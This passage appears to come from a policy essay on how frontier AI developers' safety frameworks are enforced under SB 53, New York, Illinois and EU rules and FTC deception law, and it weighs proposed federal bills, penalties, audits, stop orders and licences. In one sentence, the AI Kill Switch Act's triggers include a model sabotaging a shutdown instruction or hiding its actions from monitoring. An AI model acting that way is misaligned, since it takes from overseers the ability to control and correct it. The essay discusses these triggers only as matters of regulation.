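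Having two documents also affects which broken promises are illegal. If Anthropic misses a deadline in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can argue that SB 53 binds it only to the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Attorney General might reply that the policy also fits the law's definition of a framework: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic probably has the better argument, because the law requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that covers all ten subjects, and the company has designated one. But the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in the voluntary policy, the system cards and the footnote.

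### Mythos Preview under each law

None of these laws would have flatly forbidden Anthropic to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026. SB 53 would mainly have required Anthropic to publish its risk assessments by the day of the launch. Launching without safeguards required by its Frontier Compliance Framework would also have been a violation. But SB 53 provides only for a penalty after a violation, and gives the state no power of its own to block a launch.

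SB 53 might not treat Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a catastrophic risk. The law's definition covers expert-level help for people who want to build weapons, but not for people who want to hack. It covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal told Mythos Preview to attack a hospital network and left it to work unsupervised, a sufficiently destructive attack could qualify, but it probably wouldn't if he supervised each step. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws without guidance, so the unsupervised case was realistic enough that Anthropic had to consider it.

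Whether Anthropic met SB 53's reporting deadline for Mythos Preview depends on what its partners did with the model during the limited release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so giving it to selected partners can count, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is developing or evaluating the model. Project Glasswing's partners were supposed to use Mythos Preview to secure software, which sounds like use. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April, but many partners had already had the model for several weeks. If they spent those weeks mainly repairing their own systems, the report was due when they got access. If they were mainly finding out what the model could do, the exception applies and Anthropic was on time. Records of what the partners did would settle this, but nobody could settle the similar dispute over Anthropic's own policy,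 because it never defined "publicly deploy".

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force that April. If they had been, Anthropic would also have needed a disclosure statement on file, and in Illinois an auditor would later have checked whether it had followed its framework. Anthropic would not have needed either state's approval to launch. Illinois exempts access given primarily for "researching" a model, which would make the early weeks of Glasswing easier to defend.

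A general release faced a stricter condition in the EU because Anthropic had signed the Code, under which signatories must find certain risks, including cyberattacks, acceptable before they go ahead. If Anthropic's managers believed in April that releasing the model to everyone would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, they could not have released it in Europe without breaking that commitment. They could have avoided this by setting lenient criteria, and the Commission could not yet have fined them. Even so, if they held that belief, the Code may have required them to hold back a general release, a decision that the Responsible Scaling Policy left to their judgement.

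### Broken promises as deception

A developer that breaks a public promise might also break consumer law, even if no AI statute covers the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

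The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies, which companies also write voluntarily. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook over claims that the company had shared data it had promised to keep private. The FTC could treat a safety framework in much the same way. If a developer told customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one that no outside expert had tested, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case.

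Most safety promises are harder to fit into the theory. OpenAI publicly promised a specific amount of computing power to its Superalignment team and reportedly broke that promise. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to reasonable customers, and someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may never have heard of the team. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers.

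The wording of the frameworks is another obstacle. If a company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, it is hard to prove that it lied. Anthropic also reserves the right to amend its policy and publishes each new version, so when it dropped its broader pledge to pause, in February 2026, it was not secretly breaking a promise. The FTC might still argue that customers had relied on the old text, but it would need to find customers who had. A deception claim based on the Mythos footnote would be even harder to make, because the footnote appears to be accurate.

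The penalties are also weak at first. The FTC usually can't collect a civil fine for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. Facebook paid no fine in its 2012 settlement, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that settlement. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, though some state consumer laws let them sue.

SB 53's ban on false statements avoids the worst of these difficulties because the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the statement affected anyone's purchase. But the ban doesn't address weak safeguards that a developer describes truthfully.

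### The enforcement record

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing its deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. It argued that a model at this level needed safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but that it was confident it had complied. It said it had meant those safeguards for models that were good at hacking and could also work alone for long periods, which this model couldn't do.

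OpenAI's interpretation would have been final under a purely voluntary framework, but under SB 53 a court could reject it. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might still be a violation, though a court would probably consider it minor. Only the Attorney General can ask a court to decide, and a watchdog's complaint doesn't oblige him to. OpenAI could also question which document is binding, since it now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties.

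If California's November lawsuit against OpenAI depends on SB 53, the judge may have to decide what it means to "comply with" a framework that repeatedly uses words like "sufficiently". A ruling would matter to every large developer, because their frameworks use similar language.

The European Commission has begun with requests for information, a normal first step. A company that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine. In the United States, an FTC official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation does not mean that any of them deceived anyone, and the agency can close one without publicly explaining what it learned.

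The government action that took a frontier model off the market in 2026 was the Commerce Department's June order on Claude Fable 5, which relied on export controls. None of the laws written for frontier AI played a part, partly because they are so new and partly because the American ones mostly let officials read documents and penalise companies afterwards.

### What the penalties cost

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. At $65 billion a year, the company takes in about $124,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would need, at that rate, to take in the amount of each penalty.

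| Penalty | Amount | Revenue time at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| A year without a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 3 minutes |
| Maximum in California, or for a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| New York's original maximum for a first violation | $10 million | 81 minutes |
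| New York's original maximum for a later violation | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU maximum, 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

The EU figure is too high for a fine imposed in 2026, because the calculation uses turnover from the preceding financial year, when Anthropic was much smaller. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, just under the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million penalty would equal about 17.5 hours of revenue. The state penalties are therefore smallest, relative to revenue, for the companies with the most powerful models.

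A company deciding whether to break its framework would compare the penalty with what it could gain. Suppose that skipping a required month of testing lets it launch a new model a month earlier, and that the model raises revenue by a tenth. If the company's revenue is $65 billion a year, the extra month of sales is worth about $540 million. Even if the Attorney General were certain to win, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, so it would take about 540 violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If each day of sales without the testing were a separate violation, the maximum penalty for a month would be about $30 million, still a small part of the gain.

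With an EU maximum of $1.95 billion, the expected fine exceeds the $540 million gain if the company thinks it has more than about a 28% chance of having to pay in full (540 ÷ 1,950). A regulator could plausibly create that much risk for an obvious breach, but less easily when the dispute is over whether a safeguard was adequate. The example also overstates the gain, since revenue isn't profit and many customers would buy a month later anyway. If the gain were a tenth as large, the state penalties would still be too small to deter a company that considered only money, but about a 3% chance of paying the full EU fine would be enough.

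Besides any fine, a lawsuit by a state brings bad headlines, takes up executives' time and may force the company to hand over internal emails. A person injured by a model could cite the company's violation of its framework as evidence of carelessness, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. For a listed company, the loss in market value could easily exceed $1 million. These consequences probably deter companies more than the fines do, but they depend on somebody finding the violation, so the Illinois audits and the whistleblower protections matter more than the size of the fines.

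### The incentive to be vague

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules they are unlikely to break. Alder, the imaginary company that promised 1,000 hours of outside testing, would break such a law by stopping after 600. A company that promised testing "appropriate to the risk" could probably stop at the same point without breaking it. A competent lawyer would advise Alder to use the vaguer wording. On this view, SB 53 could leave the public with less information than a purely voluntary system, in which a company could announce an ambitious target without risking a penalty for missing it.

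The separate compliance documents at Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with this worry, but they also reduce the problem, because a company can still make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, which the statutory duty to comply probably doesn't cover. Anthropic's retreat from firm commitments in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, is weaker evidence for the worry than its timing suggests. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before California enacted the law, and the rewritten policy wasn't the one Anthropic had designated under it.

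The small penalties also weaken the incentive to be vague. A company that earns $1 million in eight minutes has little financial reason to remove a useful promise for fear of breaking it. This is only a limited defence of the laws, though, because such small penalties also give the company little reason to be careful. If legislators raised the fines to EU levels without setting minimum content for the frameworks, companies would have more reason to be vague.

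New York addresses this more directly by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail". A framework that promised only "testing appropriate to the risk" would arguably fail that requirement, and the state's new office can write regulations that explain how much detail is enough. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53. A company that weakens its framework must also publish and justify the change within 30 days, so critics can see which numbers it removed, though this helps only if the framework contained numbers in the first place.

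The Illinois auditors may not help much with vague frameworks, because they check whether a company followed its framework, and a vague one is easy to follow. An auditor could use the assessment of internal controls to complain that nobody at the company can tell what the rules require, but the Act doesn't oblige the company to make them clearer. The EU's Code deals with vagueness better than any of the state laws, because it specifies risks that every signatory must assess, and the Commission can question the assessments. A developer that called its cyber risk acceptable without explaining why could expect the Commission to ask for its reasons.

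## What governance bodies could demand instead

A legislature that finds these laws too weak has options besides raising the fines. It can make a developer write down its reasons for releasing or withholding a model, have somebody check them, set limits from outside, or take the decision away from the company. It can also let the company decide but make the company pay for any damage.

### Written reasons

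The mildest demand governance bodies could make is that developers publish a record of each decision to release or withhold a model. The record would state which rules the developer consulted, what they required, who made the decision, who objected, and what would change it. If Anthropic had been required to publish such a record in April 2026, readers would not have had to reconstruct the Mythos Preview decision from a footnote.

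The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill (H.R. 9925), would require part of this. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it deploys the model. Larger developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they use such assessments to decide on release and internal use. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could send the assessments to the Commerce Department and publish them later. That exception would probably have suited the first weeks of Project Glasswing.

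The reporting duty starts with deployment, so a company that kept a model entirely in-house wouldn't have to publish its reasons. Written reasons can also be bad, or too general to disagree with. Later reviewers would benefit most, because they could compare what managers wrote before a launch with what happened after it.

### Audits and government tests

A stronger demand is that someone outside the company check its decision, though the company still makes it. The federal government already offers one such check. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for voluntary government testing of models that are good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then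 give the government access for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can release a model regardless of the test results.

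The public learns very little from this arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell what standard the government applied.

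Congress could make testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to do this. Under their bill, developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Testers with that much access could learn far more than ordinary users, but a government store of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies.

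The FRONTIER Act relies on two layers of private auditing. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years, would need a yearly procedural audit like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The IVO would conduct a substantive review, judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

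An IVO would report at least every six months, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so managers couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether those corrections were enough.

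The bill's standard for "enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects $5 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 10% chance that it will lead to a cyberattack causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly those running hospitals that might be attacked. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count.

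A developer could be fined for refusing the IVO access or failing to respond to its report. But the bill has no express penalty for not making a recommended correction, although later regulations might add one. At least one of the plans House members proposed in November 2026 would let officials order corrections.

Timing is another weakness. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, objects that the market for licensed verifiers would take years to set up, while the bill would override state rules on the same subjects immediately. The dates in the bill support this objection. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed to hire one, so the first compulsory assessment could easily come 18 months or more after enactment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an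 online post, casts doubt on whether the responsible office could cope with writing rules, licensing IVOs and reviewing incident reports, among many other duties.

### Limits set from outside

A regulator could go further and write the capability thresholds itself, or forbid a release until it has accepted the developer's safety case. Britain has used safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator has to show how it controls the hazards, and it can't run the platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. A law could require the kind of safety case that Google DeepMind already writes, but have someone outside the company decide whether to accept it.

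Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, uses a hazard scale. On such a scale, an outside body defines levels of danger and attaches duties to each, much as biosafety levels determine what protection a laboratory needs for a given germ. Companies could then no longer decide for themselves whether to list hacking as a danger, a point on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks differ.

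The FRONTIER Act takes a smaller step in this direction. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the bill's includes help with making a cyber weapon, if that help isn't publicly available and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. So a framework that ignored hacking would probably fail the requirements.

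The main weakness of fixed limits is that they go out of date. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but couldn't lower it. Suppose a dangerous model needs 2 × 10^26 operations today, and better algorithms cut that to a third within a year. Another company could then build an equally dangerous model with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and the law wouldn't cover it. The upper tiers have a similar gap because each requires revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would fall outside them.

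Limits written in words last longer, but somebody has to interpret them. If a regulator copied Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" into law, officials would face the same dispute over its meaning that Anthropic had over Mythos Preview, although, unlike Anthropic, they would have no product to sell.

### Orders to stop, and licences

Governments can replace the developer's judgement after a release, by ordering the company to stop, or before it, by requiring a licence. The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed power of the first kind:

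1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
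3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A developer can't go to court over a provisional order alone unless it argues that the power itself is unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence, compared with only 18 days for the June suspension of Fable 5.

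The fine for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day, so it could afford the fine. The bill's prison terms of up to 10 years for wilful violations would probably worry the company's executives more.

The federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. This limit seems to be a response to the June order on Fable 5. But that order was based on the danger of foreign military use, and Commerce could argue that the limit doesn't cover such orders.

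Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, reports that under the company's draft, officials seeking to suspend a model would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. A judge would protect well against political misuse, but may need time to understand an unfamiliar danger. Anthropic has also been the target of a suspension order, so it has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to get.

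The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has lower triggers. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene if a model's unintended conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or if the model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring. The department would issue graduated orders, perhaps starting by reducing the model's computing power or disabling one ability. But the Act applies only after an incident, and a well-behaved model that helped criminals break into banks might never trigger it.

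Canada's government proposed a similar stop power in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have ordered audits and corrective measures. The bill left much of its detail, including the definition of a high-impact system, to later regulations. It lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

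Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan, AI companies would first need a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

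A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps when nobody can show in advance that a model is dangerous. It also makes officials responsible for every delay. They are likely to be too cautious, because everybody will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the repairs that defenders couldn't make while an application waited. That could change if a president tells them to hurry. Requiring Congress to approve individual companies would add the risk that lawmakers reward friends and punish critics. The plan also doesn't yet define "AI company".

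Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would take part of the release decision away from developers. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Depending on how the criteria combine, a model like Mythos Preview might already be close to meeting them.

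### Making developers pay

Liability leaves the release decision with the developer, but if victims can sue, the company has a reason to weigh the profit from a launch against the damage it might do to other people. Crowell & Moring lists two bills of this kind, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. *Be It Enacted*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that existing common law provides enough liability for the next few years and proposes adding only transparency requirements.

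Liability is limited by what a company can pay. Suppose an early launch would earn a developer $540 million, as in the earlier example, but carry a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the launch is a bad idea. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $500 million, and the launch looks profitable. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their losses, which is hard when an attacker used several tools.

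Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. An insurer pays claims out of its own money, so it would want to inspect the safeguards and could charge careful developers less. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier models have not yet caused a catastrophe. The nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners buy private insurance and share any further losses through an industry pool, for a total of about $16 billion. The law also limits their liability, so the public carries the risk of losses above that total.

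The FRONTIER Act would weaken this incentive for auditors. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. A careless IVO could still lose its licence, but it wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

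### What the midterms changed

Of the American proposals described here, only the executive order is in effect. It is also the easiest to undo, because a president can revoke it without Congress.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive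 dialogue".

In July the sponsors introduced its frontier section as a separate bill. They cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and extended reporting to thefts of model weights and losses of control that had hurt nobody. The bill would probably have covered the July breach of Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, concludes that the government would learn a great deal under the bill but could act only on large events.

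LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which also include disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate plan.

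Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A strict law would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. In September he mocked AI leaders for requesting rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By early December, lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should include, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

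### The case for binding rules

The argument for taking some of the decision away from developers has four premises:

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who never dealt with its developer.
2. The developer collects most of the profit from a release and bears only part of the harm, so it will sometimes accept more risk than the public would.
3. A company can rewrite or reinterpret a voluntary rule when following it becomes expensive.
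4. An outside body with power over releases would improve enough decisions to justify its costs.

Developers concede the first premise by having safety frameworks. The second requires only that managers sometimes choose the money, and a few bad releases could outweigh many good refusals. Defenders of the companies could cite Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, which their developers held back even though they could have sold them, but these cases show only that managers don't always choose the money.

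Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause supports the third premise. Karnofsky replied that the old pledge demanded something unreasonable. Even if he is right, the people who decided this worked for the company the pledge restricted.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Officials have no shares in the developer, but they have other interests. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees AI as an engine for the American stock market, and an official who answers to him might hesitate to suspend a leading company's best product. A company's conflict of interest is a good reason to move the decision only if the new decision-maker has a weaker one. Licensed verifiers and judges probably meet that condition more easily than a cabinet secretary.

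### The case for leaving the decision with developers

The opposing argument accepts that companies make mistakes and claims that governments would make worse ones:

1. Developers understand their models better than any regulator does.
2. The dangers change faster than governments can write rules.
3. Excessive caution also does harm, for example by keeping tools from defenders.
4. Rules at home restrain careful companies while rivals abroad carry on.
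5. The largest companies will end up shaping the rules to suit themselves.

The companies are usually right about how their models work, but they have no special authority on how much danger a hospital should face from somebody else's product, and the NSA may know more than they do about who is planning to attack the hospital. A regulator can also borrow expertise. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract to specialists and provides for expert panels. But an agency has to understand the specialists' answers, and Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

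The objection that regulation is too slow applies mainly to detailed rules. Anthropic went from announcing Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in two months, while the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days just to write the first regulations. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took Fable 5 offline on the day it sent a letter. Governments with broad powers can move quickly, but companies can't predict what they will do. A statute could set companies' duties and the appeals process, leave the numbers to regulators, and reserve emergency powers for surprises. Regulators would still often be behind the newest models.

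The third premise is true, and it counts against licences more than against audits, because an audit that runs while a company prepares its launch may cause no delay. The premise also counts against developers' judgement, since companies can be too cautious as well.

A binding rule that covers every developer can solve the problem that Anthropic gives as its reason for avoiding firm promises. In the earlier table, Rival scored five points more by proceeding than by pausing, whatever Careful did. A penalty of more than five points for proceeding would make Rival pause, and Careful could then pause without losing its influence. This works only if the law can reach Rival. It could reach a foreign company that sells to Americans, but one that publishes its model's weights from abroad would be much harder to stop.

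Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it, is a serious risk. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and OpenAI's first endorsement of a federal audit mandate covered only parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it places the heaviest duties on a handful of companies and spares start-ups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin argues that this gives smaller innovators room to compete. Capture can weaken safety rules, but a captured agency may be no worse for safety than letting developers decide alone, since they would then be regulating themselves anyway. It could be much worse for competition if the rules kept newcomers out.

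### Aircraft, banks and reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried most of these arrangements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, must certify a new aircraft but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, partly because they have the expertise. During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn the full extent of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the employees who do the delegated work and by protecting those employees from pressure.

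The case weakens the argument from expertise, because the people who understood the aircraft best worked for the company that wanted to sell it. It also weakens confidence in licences, because the aircraft had one and the FAA didn't ground it until after the second crash. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but they would rely just as heavily on a developer to tell them about late changes.

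Resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR's embedded team, have a mixed record. Dozens of them were at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost about $6 billion, and Senate investigators later found that the bank had kept important information from its regulator. Access doesn't guarantee that examiners see what matters. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors did see many of the problems. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had legal power to force changes but used it too slowly. An IVO that can only recommend corrections would have less power than those supervisors had.

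Nuclear licensing relies most heavily on prior approval. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small American reactor, and the technical review took about three and a half years, ending in August 2020. A review that long can make sense for a design that may run for decades, but a frontier model would be several generations out of date by the end of it. Nuclear regulators can also ask for a calculation of how often serious accidents would occur, because engineers know a lot about how pumps and valves fail. Nobody can yet calculate anything comparable for a new model, so a faster AI licence would have to rest on weaker evidence than a reactor licence.

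### Mythos Preview under four regimes

Suppose a very large developer has a model like Mythos Preview, and no threshold in its voluntary framework applies to the model. The company wants to give it to selected partners now and put it on general sale in two months.

| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer | Its own tests, plus classified government tests if it takes part | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None needed, since the order doesn't bind the developer |
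| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an order | The developer's assessments, IVO reports and the Secretary's findings | The IVO has 72 hours to refer an imminent danger; an order takes effect when served | A hearing first, then a federal court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, unless a judge suspends the model | An evaluator's findings and the government's case | The evaluator has 72 hours to report; the court then sets the pace | Ordinarily to a higher court |
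| Jayapal's charter plan | A federal authority | Tests in an isolated government facility | Depends on a bill not yet written | Depends on a bill not yet written |

Under the executive order, the NSA would very likely designate Mythos Preview. If the government had received the model on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using it, a full 30-day period would have ended on 26 March. Some of Anthropic's partners probably had the model before then, so waiting for the period to end might have delayed their work by a week or two. Officials could have warned Anthropic about a danger it had missed, but they couldn't have stopped a general release.

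The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for a developer to have no applicable threshold, because its legally required framework would have to cover cyber weapons. The developer could still launch the model without permission. If the model's new abilities invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, the IVO would have seven days to report that to the government.

Whether the Secretary could then stop the launch depends on how the bill defines "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Taken literally, these definitions cover a present risk even when the harm itself isn't near. A general release of a model that helps people break into hospitals could therefore qualify on the first day, before any attack. The court would overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful,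 so the Secretary would have a lot of room for judgement.

Under Anthropic's draft, the same launch would be much harder to stop because the government would have to convince a judge that the danger itself was imminent. A model that nobody had yet misused might not meet that standard. By the time officials had evidence of a planned attack, the attackers could have had access to the model for weeks.

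Only the charter plan would have required the developer to get permission before putting the model on general sale. The partners might have had to wait too, if the eventual bill counted limited access as a release. They then could not have used the model to repair their software, while any rival that had built a similar model in another country could have kept using its own.
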